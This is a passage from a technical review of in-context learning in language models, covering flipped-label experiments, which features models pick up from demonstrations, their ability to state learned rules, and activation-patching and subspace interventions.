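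These differences explain most of the disagreement. Min and colleagues tested mostly small models with short prompts and used a measure that ignores confidence. Each of these choices makes the effect of random labels look smaller. Wei and colleagues counted a model as overriding its prior if its accuracy fell below 50%. Kossen and colleagues also required the model to become as confident about flipped labels as about ordinary ones, so they could conclude that models fail to overcome the prior even when most of their answers followed the flipped labels.

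Wei and colleagues concluded that small models do not change their predictions, but Kossen and colleagues found changes even in some models with 7 billion parameters. The second result is more convincing because Kossen and colleagues used longer learning curves and finer measures, although the two groups also tested different models. None of these experiments can show which feature a model matched to the labels, since that requires prompts where two features fit equally well.

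### Solving the task before choosing the word

Tao, Chen and Liu (2024), in *Inference and Verbalization Functions During In-Context Learning*, propose that a model first uses an inference function to represent the answer, then a verbalization function to turn it into one of the prompt's label words. Such a model could tolerate strange label words because it would work out the answer before choosing a word for it.

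They tested the idea with activation patching. In one run, the labels for an entailment task are "true" and "false", and the model is about to answer "true". In the other, "cat" means true and "dog" means false, and the model is about to answer "dog" to a different question. The researchers copied the vector at the last token from the first run into the second, one layer at a time. There are three likely outcomes:

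- "dog", if the copied vector does not yet contain a usable answer;
- "cat", if it contains the answer and the remaining layers translate it;
- "true", if the model has already chosen the word.

In Gemma-7B, which has 28 layers, the output was mostly "dog" up to layer 17. At layers 18 to 20 it switched to "cat", or the equivalent word, at least 70% of the time for nearly every set of labels. In later layers "true" gradually took over. Tao and colleagues found a similar sequence in three other models, including the 70-billion-parameter Llama 3.1, and on sentiment and news topics.

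The copied vector might have contained only a description of the sentence pair, which the later layers used to solve the task again. To check this, the researchers made the first run perform a different task on the same kind of text, such as detecting negation, while the second run still performed entailment. Copying the vector could then transfer the right answer only if the first run had already computed it. The success rate varied between tasks but was clearly above the 50% expected by chance in all but one case. The researchers regard this evidence as weaker than that from the main experiment.

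In terms of the feature-identification account, the inference stage detects the relevant feature in the query, and the verbalization stage uses its pairing with a label. Changing the labels could then disrupt only the second stage. But the experiments don't explain how the model chose the feature. When the researchers changed the task, they also added written instructions, so the model did not have to discover the task from the labels. They focused on prompts where accuracy was above 70%, so the results may not hold where the model does poorly with unrelated labels.

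### Patterns in random tokens

A model tested on a familiar dataset may have seen the task before. Niu, Dutta and colleagues (2025) avoided this problem in *Illusion or Algorithm?* by building tasks from random tokens. They tested several Llama models and the Pythia family, which was trained on public text and ranges from 14 million to 12 billion parameters.

The simplest task was to continue a random sequence that had appeared earlier in the prompt. Every Pythia model with at least 410 million parameters got 93% or more right. Because the sequences were random, recall of training text alone can't explain the result. But an induction head could copy the sequences without identifying features.

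A second task comes closer to the six reviews. Each example is a string of random tokens followed by a label, and one token in the string determines the label. With two such tokens and two labels, accuracy fell as the researchers added irrelevant tokens:

| Irrelevant tokens per string | Pythia, 12 billion | Llama 3.1, 8 billion |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 99.4% | 100.0% |
| 1 | 98.6% | 100.0% |
| 2 | 95.0% | 99.1% |
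| 5 | 82.3% | 90.7% |
| 10 | 66.9% | 71.8% |

The models could evidently learn an arbitrary link between a token and a label from the prompt alone. Counting exactly how often each token appeared with each label should have worked better on the longer strings, since a random token will seldom appear repeatedly with the same label. The decline suggests that the models compute something less precise than an exact count, perhaps because attention spreads over the irrelevant tokens.

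Copying was also less accurate with rare tokens. The researchers estimated a token's frequency from its position in the tokenizer's vocabulary, where common tokens tend to come first. In the 12-billion-parameter Pythia, this position had a correlation of −0.76 with copying accuracy. The accuracy gap between common and rare tokens narrowed early in training but never closed. This is evidence against the idea that induction heads copy all tokens equally well.

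Some simple properties were hard to use. When the task was to repeat the token at a fixed position in a string of four, the same model was right 90.1% of the time for the last position and 77.8% for the first, but only 22.4% and 29.7% for the two in the middle. This difference implies that the model represented some positions better than others.

### Current models

In recent models, the pairing of inputs and labels clearly affects the answers, but it doesn't always outweigh the meaning of the label words. Gao and Gao measured both effects in four sizes of Qwen3, using prompts with twelve demonstrations. The flipped-label margin is the effect of the pairing minus the effect of the words' meaning, so a positive number means that the model favors the flipped answer.

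| Parameters | Effect of the demonstrations (nats) | Effect of word meaning (nats) | Flipped-label margin (nats) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.6 billion | 1.07 | 1.10 | −0.03 |
| 1.7 billion | 1.72 | 1.58 | +0.14 |
| 4 billion | 2.87 | 2.52 | +0.35 |
| 8 billion | 3.90 | 2.85 | +1.05 |

The smallest model is evenly balanced, while the largest favors the flipped answer by odds of nearly three to one. Larger models also respond more strongly to the meaning of the words, but their response to the demonstrations grows faster. This supports the 2023 finding about size. Instruction tuning made both effects about 2.5 times as large in the 4-billion-parameter model, at 7.30 and 6.75. It made this model more confident without changing the balance much.

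*Semantic Anchors in In-Context Learning* (Krishna Kumar, 2025) tested eight open models with 1 to 12 billion parameters. With eight flipped demonstrations, the instruction-tuned Llama 3.1 with 8 billion parameters scored 47.4% on movie reviews, down from 92.5% with correct labels. The paper concludes that models of this size cannot override the meaning of label words, because their "semantic override rate" was exactly zero. But this rate counts answers that match both the true label and the flipped label, which always differ, so it would be zero for any model, even one that followed the flipped labels perfectly.

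The accuracy figures are more useful, because a score near 50% means that the two influences roughly canceled out. A single flipped example lowered accuracy on sentiment by only 5 to 10 points, while eight lowered it by more than 40, so with longer prompts the model might have followed the flipped labels more often than the usual ones. The prompts also told the model to classify the sentiment of each review as "POS" or "NEG", so when it gave the usual answer, it was following a written instruction that the demonstrations contradicted.

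Results from other kinds of tests also vary. *Understanding In-Context Learning Beyond Transformers* (2025) reports that transformers, state-space models (which carry information forward in a running summary) and hybrids of the two all learn flipped labels, and that models with attention gain most from extra demonstrations. But a model that starts by giving the usual answers scores far below chance against flipped labels, so it can gain a lot and still get fewer than half right. In *Fine-Tuned In-Context Learners for Efficient Adaptation* (2025), demonstrations alone worked badly when "yes" and "no" swapped meanings in a navigation puzzle, and fine-tuning the weights worked much better.

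Liu (2026), in *In-Context Fixation*, repeated the random-label experiment on six models with 0.8 to 8 billion parameters and again found that random labels did little harm. But when all eight labels were "cat", the models recognized descriptions of dogs at most 12% of the time, compared with 51–86% when the labels were balanced. This result is understandable, because the rule "always answer cat" fits those demonstrations perfectly.

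When Liu also used five nonsense words as labels, four models gave these words 42–67% of the total probability and "dog" less than 0.2%. Liu considers this inconsistent with Bayesian inference over latent concepts. But a Bayesian learner could also infer from eight examples that the answer will be a nonsense word, even if it could not tell which one. The scoring method matters here, because researchers who compare only the probabilities of "cat" and "dog" can miss that the model gives little probability to either.

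Readings from the layers of one of these models, the 1-billion-parameter Llama 3.2, fit the two stages that Tao and colleagues propose. When every label was "cat", the middle layers still favored the correct animal in almost every case, and the last few layers replaced that answer with "cat".

Longer prompts help models follow flipped labels, but it is unclear how much. Agarwal and colleagues tested prompts with hundreds of examples in 2024. Krishna Kumar cites their work as evidence that smaller models still struggle to reverse the meaning of labels, while Liu cites it as evidence that many examples can overcome a model's biases. Both could be right if the outcome depends on model size. *Belief Dynamics Reveal the Dual Nature of In-Context Learning and Activation Steering* (2025) repeated their flipped-label test on financial news. The model eventually followed the flipped labels, but it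 needed substantially more examples than it did to adopt a persona.

The largest current models may well follow flipped labels more readily if the trend in the Qwen3 family continues. This is an extrapolation, because the measurements of that family only go up to 8 billion parameters and twelve demonstrations.

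## Which features language models pick up, and whether they can name them

A model that answers "foo" for happy reviews could be using sentiment, length or a property that nobody thought to check. Researchers have tried to find out which by asking the model to state the rule, or by giving it examples in which two features fit the labels equally well and then testing it on inputs where the two features predict different labels.

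### Sixteen demonstrations and two possible rules

Si and colleagues gave ambiguous prompts to two versions of GPT-3, the base model and the instruction-tuned text-davinci-002. Each prompt contained 16 shuffled demonstrations, eight labeled "1" and eight labeled "0", in which two features both matched every label. The researchers then tested the models on 1,200 inputs where the features disagreed, averaged the results over three sets of demonstrations, and corrected for any general tendency to favor one label.

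Each test paired the feature that a dataset normally records with an alternative. For reviews, the usual feature was sentiment, and the alternatives included topic, length and the final punctuation mark. For online comments, it was toxicity, and the alternatives included the group mentioned. The other two datasets tested entailment and yes-or-no questions about a passage. The table gives the share of answers that followed the usual feature rather than the alternative, for some of the pairs.

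| Usual feature | Alternative | Base GPT-3 | Instruction-tuned GPT-3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sentiment | Final punctuation mark | 98.3% | 99.1% |
| Sentiment | Length | 98.4% | 98.6% |
| Sentiment | Words in capitals | 92.0% | 98.4% |
| Sentiment | Film or restaurant | 56.1% | 92.4% |
| Toxicity | Gender or sexuality | 47.9% | 45.9% |
| Toxicity | Words in capitals | 32.4% | 48.8% |
| Entailment | Genre of the text | 11.5% | 65.9% |
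| Entailment | Word overlap | 30.5% | 60.8% |
| Yes or no | Question word | 39.8% | 79.7% |
| Yes or no | Passage length | 37.8% | 74.6% |

Both models strongly preferred sentiment to the superficial features of a review. The paper's main example of a strong preference is between sentiment and topic, but only the instruction-tuned model strongly preferred one to the other. The base model averaged 56%, which is close to indifferent. With only three sets of demonstrations, though, that average could also mean that some prompts pushed the model firmly toward sentiment and others toward topic.

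Instruction tuning made the biggest difference on the tasks with two texts. The base model mostly followed genre or word overlap, while the tuned model mostly followed entailment. Si and colleagues suggest that the tuning may have included similar tasks. If so, familiarity with the task could explain the tuned model's preference for entailment, and the result would fit task recognition just as well as it fits feature identification.

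The Bayesian account would express these preferences as prior odds, but Si and colleagues reach no conclusion about how they arise in pretraining. They cite Lovering and colleagues, who found that fine-tuned models favor features that are easier to extract from their representations, but say that extending this measure of extractability to in-context learning isn't straightforward. Such a measure for in-context learning would let the feature-identification account predict the numbers in the table instead of fitting them afterwards.

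### Changing the preference

Si and colleagues then tried four ways to steer the models toward a chosen feature:

- Label words replaced "1" and "0" with words that describe the feature, such as "short" and "long".
- An instruction at the start of the prompt described the feature.
- An explanation followed each demonstration, for example that the review ends with an exclamation mark and so the answer is 1.
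- Disambiguating examples replaced half of the demonstrations. In these, only the chosen feature matched the label.

The next table gives the average changes in percentage points. The figures for the usual feature leave out sentiment, which was already near its maximum.

| | Usual feature, base | Usual feature, tuned | Alternative, base | Alternative, tuned |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Starting share | 39.5% | 59.1% | 46.9% | 30.5% |
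| Label words | +11.9 | +7.1 | +15.6 | +24.4 |
| Instruction | +1.6 | +12.2 | −2.4 | +24.2 |
| Explanations | +14.4 | +6.9 | +14.3 | +33.8 |
| Disambiguating examples | +12.9 | +9.4 | +18.6 | +21.1 |

Instructions had almost no effect on the base model, as expected without instruction tuning. More surprisingly, label words or explanations sometimes worked better than disambiguating examples, even though only the examples add new evidence to the tally of which feature fits.

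The averages hide large differences between features. The table below gives the share of the tuned model's answers that followed the alternative feature instead of sentiment.

| Alternative to sentiment | Ambiguous prompt | Disambiguating examples | Instruction | Label words | Explanations |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Film or restaurant | 7.6% | 99.3% | 98.9% | 99.5% | 73.6% |
| Words in capitals | 1.6% | 43.8% | 38.3% | 12.8% | 44.0% |
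| Length | 1.4% | 23.9% | 18.9% | 72.3% | 57.4% |
| Final punctuation mark | 0.9% | 2.0% | about 15% | 3.4% | 49.5% |

In the disambiguating examples, the final punctuation mark matches all 16 labels, while sentiment matches only eight, no better than chance. The model still followed sentiment on 98% of the test reviews. An ordinary preference for sentiment can't explain this result, because for a Bayesian learner that assumes 10% label noise, the eight conflicting demonstrations would shift the odds toward punctuation by a factor of 9⁸, or about 43 million.

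A simpler explanation is that the model barely detected the punctuation mark. Sentiment would then be the only feature it could use. The examples would support the ordinary and reversed mappings equally, and a prior association between "1" and "positive" would favor the ordinary one. The weak effect of the instruction fits this explanation. Si and colleagues also suspect that models have more trouble recognizing features such as word overlap, though they did not measure how well the models represent any of the features. Topic, which the model evidently could detect, went from 7.6% to 99.3% with the same number of disambiguating examples.

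### Ambiguous prompts in newer models

A small newer model needed less evidence on an easier task. *Contextualize-then-Aggregate* (2025) tested the 2-billion-parameter version of Google's Gemma 2 on prompts with ten demonstrations. Seven of them were consistent with both the intended task and a rule of copying the input. The other three ruled out copying, and they were enough for the model to get 95% right.

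*Out of Support, Not Out of Reach* (2026) compared ambiguous demonstrations with ones that identify the task, in models with 30 and 235 billion parameters. In one task, the model had to name a particular sport for a given country, and in the other, a particular person, such as the founder, for a given company. The queries were the same in both conditions, and each prompt had two, four or eight demonstrations. Both models were more accurate with the identifying demonstrations, and the gap generally widened with more demonstrations.

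The growing gap suggests that the larger models accumulate evidence about the relation between input and answer instead of merely picking up the format. But neither study tests one named feature against another, so we can't tell from them whether newer models share GPT-3's preference for sentiment over length. *In-Context Learning (and Unlearning) of Length Biases* (2025) examines length as a statistical bias that models can pick up from demonstrations. A model that ignores length when sentiment fits equally well may still use length when nothing else fits, just as the bird-classifying networks increasingly relied on the background once its signal was strong enough.

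### Labels that come from the model's own activations

Researchers can also choose a feature that has no name. Li, Xiong and colleagues (2025), in *Language Models Are Capable of Metacognitive Monitoring and Control*, took the labels from the activations of the model they were testing. They used sentences that describe moral or immoral behavior and produced each label in four steps:

1. Run the model on the sentence and record the residual stream at one layer.
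2. Average the vectors over the sentence's tokens.
3. Project the average onto a chosen direction, which gives a single number.
4. Turn that number into one of two labels, depending on whether it is high or low.

The prompt then paired sentences with these labels, and the model had to label a new sentence without a description of the direction.

One direction came from logistic regression, which finds the direction that best separates moral from immoral sentences. The others were principal components, which are perpendicular directions ordered from most to least variation in the activations. Most of these components had little overlap with the moral direction and no obvious meaning.

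In Llama 3.1 8B, accuracy increased with the number of examples for both the moral direction and the principal components. It rose fastest for the moral direction and leveled off at a higher level. Principal components that explain more of the variance were easier to learn, as Shi and colleagues' theory of linear attention predicts, since their best low-rank layer keeps the directions with the largest variance. Accuracy for the same component also differed between layers, so variance and meaning do not fully explain the results.

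The model always did significantly worse than an ideal observer, which predicts the labels as well as is theoretically possible. Under the feature-identification account, this means that the activations contained the feature but the scoring or the readout only partly used it.

The task is strong evidence that a model can identify an unnamed feature from examples. Li, Xiong and colleagues interpret the results as evidence that models can monitor their own activations, but a model could succeed without any knowledge of its own workings. The sentence determines the activations and the activations determine the label, so the label is also a function of the text. A model could learn to label sentences about cruelty "0" and sentences about kindness "1" in the same way that it learns to label reviews. A useful control would be to give a different model the same sentences and labels. If it learned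 them equally well, the original model's access to its own activations would offer no advantage.

### Telling dropout from noise

In *Language models recognize dropout and Gaussian noise applied to their activations*, Fornasiere, Bronzi and colleagues from the AI safety organization LawZero altered a model's activations while it processed a sentence. They either set a random share of the entries to zero and scaled up the rest (dropout) or added random numbers from a normal distribution (Gaussian noise). They could apply either change to any sentence, so the wording gave no clue to the label.

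Each prompt contained one to nine pairs of labeled examples, with one sentence of each kind per pair. The model then had to identify which change had been applied to a test sentence. The researchers tested many combinations of strengths, within a range where the models could still answer simple questions about the sentences.

Averaged over all strengths, Qwen3 with 32 billion parameters got more than 70% right after nine pairs. The 14-billion-parameter version started at chance but did about as well as the larger one after seven or nine pairs. Llama 3.1 with 8 billion parameters and Olmo 3.1 with 32 billion improved only slightly. After a single pair, the larger Qwen3 was near chance when both changes were weak, but reached about 61% when both were at their strongest. It reached 70–75% when one was strong and the other weak, presumably because the difference in strength was an additional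 clue.

Olmo appears to have learned the wrong feature. Its accuracy reached 75% when dropout was strong and noise was weak, but fell as low as 25% when noise was strong and dropout was weak. It had apparently associated the word "dropout" with any noticeable disturbance. Strength is a distractor feature here, and an average accuracy close to 50% would have hidden that the model had learned something.

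The label words also mattered. With one pair of examples, the larger Qwen3 was usually more accurate with correct labels than with swapped ones, by up to 21 percentage points. Swapping made a similar difference with "masking" and "jitter", which are near-synonyms of the two terms, but no consistent difference with "X" and "Y". This resembles the experiments with flipped sentiment labels, where a prior for the usual mapping competes with the demonstrations. Surprisingly, the models have such a prior for disturbances that, according to their technical reports, they did not undergo in training.

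These results show that in-context learning can use a property of the activations that does not come from the input text. The model may not need a concept of its own activations to do this. Dropout and noise leave different traces in the vectors at the sentence's tokens, and attention heads may be able to match those traces with labels as they would match sentiment.

### Predicting with a rule and stating it

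Liu and colleagues tested whether models can name what they have learned, using artificial rules with a known structure. Each input has seven or eight attributes (x1, x2 and so on), each of which is low, medium or high. The label is HELP or HURT. A rule sets conditions on three or four attributes, for example that x1 must be at least medium and x5 at most medium. The other four attributes don't affect the label. Some rules require every condition to hold (AND), others at least one (OR), and others at least some number $m$ of them. The study covered 48 rules, with 100 or 200 demonstrations for each.

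Such a test is fair only if the demonstrations determine the rule. The researchers therefore listed every rule of the right form and checked which ones fit. In 47 of the 48 cases, only the correct rule fit all 100 demonstrations, and with 200 demonstrations this was true in all 48. Si and colleagues, in contrast, designed their ambiguous prompts so that the demonstrations fit two rules.

The researchers tested Qwen2.5 72B, Llama 3.1 70B, Gemma 2 27B and Mistral Small 24B. The models answered held-out queries directly and, in a separate run, stated the rule as a list of attributes with their allowed levels. A stated rule counted as correct if it gave the right label for every input checked. The table gives the range across the four models.

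| | AND | OR | At least $m$ |
|---|---|---|---|
| Accuracy of direct predictions | 72–83% | 69–80% | 67–73% |
| Accuracy of the stated rule | 52–63% | 50–51% | 51–53% |
| Average number of attributes in the stated rule | 7.2–7.5 | 6.9–7.5 | 6.6–7.5 |
| Stated rule correct, from demonstrations alone | 0–6% | 0% | 0% |
| Correct when the prompt gives the relevant attributes | 19–84% | 0% | 0% |
| Correct when it also gives their allowed levels | 97–100% | 81–100% | 0–100% |
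| Correct when it also gives $m$ | | | 81–100% |

The models predicted well above chance, but the rules they stated were almost never correct. On a shared set of queries, the stated rules contradicted between 32% and 39% of the correct direct predictions. The main error was listing too many attributes, and no model ever named exactly the relevant ones. Half of the inputs had seven attributes and half had eight, so a model that listed 7.5 on average listed every attribute every time.

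A stated rule can have accuracy close to chance even when much of it is right. Suppose a model states an AND rule with every relevant condition correct, but adds a condition on each of the four irrelevant attributes that allows two of the three levels. Only (2/3)⁴, or 20%, of the true HELP cases meet all four extra conditions. The rule still labels every HURT case correctly, so its accuracy on balanced queries is 60%. Adding the same conditions to an OR rule would make it answer HELP almost every time and reduce its accuracy to 51%. The accuracy of the stated rules therefore understates how much the models had picked up, although the models also got many levels wrong, especially with OR.

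The researchers also told the models parts of the correct rule. Naming the relevant attributes helped considerably with AND rules, so choosing among the attributes must have been a large part of the difficulty. It did not help with OR rules, where the models tended to allow too many levels.

The high scores when the prompt gave both attributes and levels are less informative than the paper suggests. For AND and OR, the attributes and levels are the whole rule, and the prompt gave them in the format of the required answer, so the models only had to copy them. When the researchers added one wrong level to each attribute's list, the share of correct rules fell in 11 of 12 combinations of model and rule type, and was between 0% and 38% for OR. The models rarely checked the information in the prompt against the demonstrations, which is a more accurate description of the result than the paper's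 conclusion that recovery of the rule is fragile.

The prompt also made the task harder than necessary. The model had to give only the rule, with no reasoning, and change an initially empty rule as little as possible. Another version of the prompt allowed a few sentences of reasoning, and a third had the model criticize and correct its first answer. Neither consistently improved the accuracy of the stated rules. But comparing eight attributes across 200 examples takes far more than a few sentences. All four models date from 2024 or early 2025, and current models that reason at length might do much better.

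### Training a model to state the rule

Liu and colleagues also trained a smaller model, Qwen2.5 with 7 billion parameters, on 3,000 "at least $m$" rules. They tested it on rules whose combinations of relevant attributes did not appear in training.

| Training | Direct predictions correct | Stated rules correct |
|---|---|---|
| None | 64% | 0% |
| Stating rules only | 50% | 96% |
| Stating rules and predicting labels | 98% | 97% |

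The training also transferred to AND and OR rules, where the jointly trained model stated at least 94% of rules correctly and got at least 97% of its predictions right. The architecture can therefore extract a complete rule from 100 or 200 demonstrations in a single answer. The untrained models either had not learned to do this or could not state the rule they had extracted.

The model in the middle row, trained only to state rules, could write down almost every rule but predicted labels no better than chance. A model can therefore state the right rule without using it to predict. The jointly trained model might use one internal result for both tasks or have learned two separate procedures. The study did not include a model trained only to predict labels, so it does not show whether practice in stating rules contributed to the jointly trained model's better predictions.

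### MIRAGE and the role of similar examples

An earlier study found the same gap in stronger models. Li, Cao and colleagues (2024), in *MIRAGE*, gave models a few examples of a rule that transforms lists of digits. For instance, the rule might turn [A, B, C] into [B+C, B+C, C], so that [3, 4, 7] becomes [11, 11, 7]. The models had to state the rule in one test and transform a new list in another. With five examples and three digits per list, the results were:

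| Model | Stated the rule | Transformed the new list |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 41% | 68% |
| GPT-4 | 47% | 68% |
| Claude 3.5 | 44% | 79% |
| Llama 3, 8 billion parameters | 15% | 30% |

The gap was present in nearly all conditions, although with eight-digit lists GPT-4 stated the rule correctly slightly more often than it transformed the list correctly. To check whether stating a rule was harder, the researchers changed one example so that it broke the rule. The accuracy of GPT-4o and Claude 3.5 fell sharply on both tasks, and the researchers concluded that the tasks were about equally difficult. The drop shows that neither task is easy to guess, but not that they are equally hard. Many wrong rules give the right output for a particular list, whereas a stated rule has to be right for every list.

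The paper also argues that a model applying a rule must be able to state it by the time it can use it. In most cases, however, the models needed fewer examples to answer a fixed test question than to state the rule. The researchers took this as evidence that predictions do not depend on rules.

Liu and colleagues provide a reason to doubt this argument. For their own rules, they calculated how many demonstrations it takes to settle a query, meaning that all the rules that still fit give the same answer to it. For 82% of the queries, this happened while more than one rule still fit. The median number of demonstrations needed was 7–21 to settle a query and 14–52 to identify the rule, depending on the type of rule. A perfect learner that kept track of every remaining rule would therefore also predict correctly before it could name the right one.

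In another, more convincing *MIRAGE* experiment, GPT-4o's accuracy on new lists fell from 76% to 56% when it was told to state a rule and then apply it. If it had already been applying the rule it could state, this instruction should have made little difference. The model may still have been following an internal procedure that was more accurate than its description of that procedure.

The paper's explanation is that models rely on examples close to the query. In one test with GPT-4o, each list had five digits and each prompt had five examples. An example counted as near if every digit was within one of the corresponding digit in the query, and far if every digit differed by more than one. Accuracy was 84% with only near examples, 66% with ordinary random examples and 49% with only far ones.

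Similarity matters, but it can't be the whole mechanism, because GPT-4o still got about half the answers right without any near examples. Near examples would also help a model that fits an approximate rule, since such a rule is most reliable close to the examples it was fitted to. If the model had identified the exact rule, though, distance from the examples should have made little difference. For simple features, the feature vote and the similarity vote described earlier are the same calculation, so evidence of similarity doesn't count against the use of features there either.

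### Does failure to state a rule count against having used it?

A model's failure to state a rule is weak evidence against feature identification, because the account doesn't require models to be able to put their features into words. Some of the directions that Llama learned to report have no obvious name. In the softer version of the account, every feature contributes according to its score, so there is no short rule to state, and an accurate description would list all the attributes with their weights. If a model had to convert such weights into a list of allowed levels, it would naturally produce overlong rules like those in Liu and colleagues' study, although nobody has shown that those rules arise this way.

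Some models have followed a rule without being able to describe it. In *Can Language Models Explain Their Own Classification Behavior?*, Sherburn, Chughtai and Evans (2024) fine-tuned GPT-3 on ten simple rules about short strings of words, such as whether a string contains a particular word. The model classified over 90% of strings correctly for every rule, including strings altered to mislead it, for example by changing "paris" to "parisian". When the researchers asked it to describe the rule, it failed in all 200 cases. When it chose between two descriptions, it did better than chance for about half of the rules, so free descriptions can miss information that a model has.

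Fine-tuning stores a rule in the weights, so this case is only an analogy for in-context learning. When Sherburn and colleagues put 64 examples in the prompt instead, GPT-3 described the rule correctly in 7% of cases and GPT-4 in 72%. They tested each model on the three kinds of rule it classified best, so the rules may have differed between the two models. Even so, the large difference suggests that one generation of models can be much better than the last at describing a rule.

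Newer models still have this weakness. Zheng, Misra and colleagues (2026), in *HERO'S JOURNEY*, tested models including GPT-5.4-mini, Gemini 3.1 Flash and Qwen3.5 on a text adventure game. In one task, the class and role of a castle's guardian determine which weapon defeats it, and the model has to infer this rule from accounts of earlier adventures. Some of the accounts follow no pattern, but the rest contain enough information to identify the rule. On average, humans outperformed the best model by 13% at acting on the rule efficiently and by 30% at stating it. Only seven people took part, so the exact margins are uncertain. Zheng and colleagues also warn that models may sometimes succeed by relying on biases from the context instead of the rule.

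We also can't safely infer from correct answers that a model used the intended rule. *LLMs model how humans induce logically structured rules* (Loo, Pavlick and Feiman, 2025) had models learn the meaning of an invented adjective such as "wudsy" from labeled objects that varied in size, color and shape. The word might mean "blue", or "blue or small, but not both". The best language models matched human behavior at least as well as Bayesian models built from logical operators, which had been the best account of how people do this task. Yet the language models seemed to infer different kinds of rules from the Bayesian models, so a similar fit to human data doesn't establish that two learners use the same rules.

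A model's stated rule is more informative when the model writes out its reasoning before it answers, because the answer can then depend on the written rule. When the model answers directly, changing the query is a better test than asking it to describe the rule. In the HELP and HURT task, a researcher could change one irrelevant attribute at a time. If the model's answers changed, its predictions would depend on attributes outside the rule, whether or not it listed them. If the answers stayed the same, the model would have learned to ignore those attributes even though it could not report this.

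## Measurements and interventions inside language models

Besides studying a model's answers, researchers can record its activations while it reads a prompt, or change those activations and see how this affects the answer.

### Reading and replacing activations

A probe can show that activations encode a property such as sentiment, but not that the model uses it. A probe can also detect something that only correlates with the property, such as a difference in vocabulary between two sets of prompts.

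Activation patching tests whether the model uses the information. Makelov, Lange and Nanda (2023), in *Is This the Subspace You Are Looking for?*, give the example of copying a component's activation from "The Eiffel Tower is in" into "The Colosseum is in" to see whether the model then answers "Paris". A feature may occupy only a few directions of a vector, however, so researchers often replace just the part that lies in a chosen subspace. For a single direction $v$ of length one, patching from prompt $A$ into prompt $B$ gives

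$$a_B^{\text{patched}} = a_B + (v^\top a_A - v^\top a_B)\,v$$

This finer test can succeed on a direction that the model never uses. Suppose an activation has two coordinates. The first is +1 for the Eiffel Tower and −1 for the Colosseum, but no later layer uses it. The second would make the model output "Paris" if it were 1, but it is 0 for both sentences. Patching either coordinate alone doesn't change the output. Patching along the diagonal, $v = (1,1)/\sqrt2$, changes the Colosseum's activation from (−1, 0) to (0, 1), and the model outputs "Paris" through a pathway that ordinary prompts don't activate.

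Copying the whole vector would reveal the error, because (1, 0) leaves the answer unchanged. Makelov and colleagues searched for a direction with a large effect on the output and found a real case in a layer that contributes almost nothing to the task they studied. They consider the residual stream less prone to this error. Patching only the rest of the vector is another useful control.

### Separability and accuracy

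Han, Song and colleagues (2024), in *Emergence of Abstractions*, measured how easily one can tell from a model's activations which task a prompt demonstrates. They used tasks with similar inputs so that vocabulary would not reveal the task. In one family, the model had to find the first word of a given part of speech, such as a noun or verb, in a sentence. In the other, it applied one of six logical operations to a pair of five-digit binary numbers. To compute their measure, concept decodability, they took the activation just before the answer, found its ten nearest neighbors among activations from known tasks, and predicted the task by majority vote.

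After one demonstration, Llama 3.1 8B's activations for all the tasks overlapped with one another and with those from control prompts that had random answers. After ten demonstrations, the activations for many tasks formed separate clusters in the middle layers. Accuracy was generally higher on tasks whose activations were easier to tell apart, and the same was true in larger and smaller models.

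Two of the exceptions were exclusive-or and its negation, which stayed mixed up with the random-answer prompts and had low accuracy. Han and colleagues suggest that this is because the model saw AND and OR more often in pretraining. The feature tally could also explain the difference, because with random inputs each output digit of AND has a correlation of 0.58 with each of the two input digits, while for exclusive-or the correlation is zero. This would also explain why the models encoded NAND and NOR well, although these are probably no more common in ordinary text than exclusive-or. Nobody has tested the two explanations against each other.

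Familiarity alone could make a task both separable and easy to perform accurately, so the researchers also intervened on the model. Replacing a layer's output with its average over 100 prompts for the correct task raised accuracy on parts of speech by about 14%, and using the average for random-answer prompts lowered it by about 15%. The effects on binary numbers were smaller, at about 2% and 6%. Fine-tuning the first ten layers improved decodability and accuracy much more than fine-tuning the last ten. That comparison is harder to interpret, because better early layers could also give later layers better information unrelated to the choice of task.

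Their experiment with a small transformer is closer to feature identification. The labels depended on one of four fixed groups, each containing four of the sixteen features. Early in training, the network treated three of the groups alike, and its predictions resembled those of a lasso over all sixteen features. Once its activations separated the groups, it ran a regression on the four relevant features. Replacing its activation with the average for another group then increased the error sharply. The network had evidently stored which features mattered and used this information, but it only had to recognize one of four groups that it had seen throughout training.

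### A small subspace that restores the answer

Tang and colleagues start from a regression model in which the inferred task has few dimensions. An input $x$ has $d$ coordinates and its label is $w^\top x$. The weights satisfy

$$w = U\beta$$

where $U$ is a $d \times r$ matrix shared by all tasks and the $r$ numbers in $\beta$ change from task to task. If every task depends on some mixture of sentiment and topic, for example, $r$ is 2 no matter how many other features a review has.

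Under the theorem's assumptions, the prediction of ridge regression splits into a regression on the $r$ relevant coordinates and a leakage term from correlations between relevant and irrelevant directions in the prompt. The error of the first part depends on $r$ rather than the total dimension $d$. The bound on the leakage grows with the total variance of the irrelevant directions, so a small $r$ doesn't by itself guarantee good predictions from a few demonstrations. The theorem concerns regression, not transformers, but it motivates the prediction that a small subspace of a language model's activations carries the inferred task.

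To test this, the researchers took 34 relations, such as country to capital, from the CounterFact collection of facts. Each clean prompt gave twelve consistent demonstrations, which the corrupted prompts made inconsistent, for instance by shuffling the labels. At layer 30 of 32 in Llama-3-8B, the researchers found the directions in which activations varied together with the correct answers, and kept enough of them to cover 98% of this shared variation. This left 68 to 73 of the 4,096 dimensions, and 45 of 3,584 in Qwen2.5-7B. The table shows accuracy on the corrupted prompts after patching.

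| Copied from the clean prompt | Llama-3-8B | Qwen2.5-7B |
|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 40.0% | 32.5% |
| Concept subspace | 60.5% | 53.0% |
| All other directions | 40.0% | 21.0% |
| Whole vector | 65.5% | 57.0% |
| Accuracy on the clean prompt itself | 66.0% | 57.0% |

In Llama, the concept subspace restored 20.5 of the 26 lost percentage points, or 78.8%, and the other 98% of the dimensions restored none. For entities that appear in two relations, the researchers also copied the subspace from a prompt for one relation into a prompt for the other. The model then gave the answer for the first relation in 58.8% of cases, compared with 2.5% with no patch, 2.3% with a random subspace of equal size, and 3.3% with a subspace estimated from an unrelated task. The effect therefore depends on which directions the patch changes, not just on how many.

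These controls leave a serious alternative, that patching copies the answer itself rather than information about the relation. Tang and colleagues chose the subspace using the vectors with which the model scores the first token of the correct answer, and they patched near the end of the network, where the activations may already contain "Paris". Both prompts end with the same query, so copying "Paris" would restore the answer without conveying anything about capitals. A swap could also work by copying the other relation's answer. Random and unrelated subspaces would fail in both cases because they miss the directions for the relevant answers. The results by layer also fit this alternative, since copying the whole vector began to redirect answers in earlier layers than copying the subspace did.

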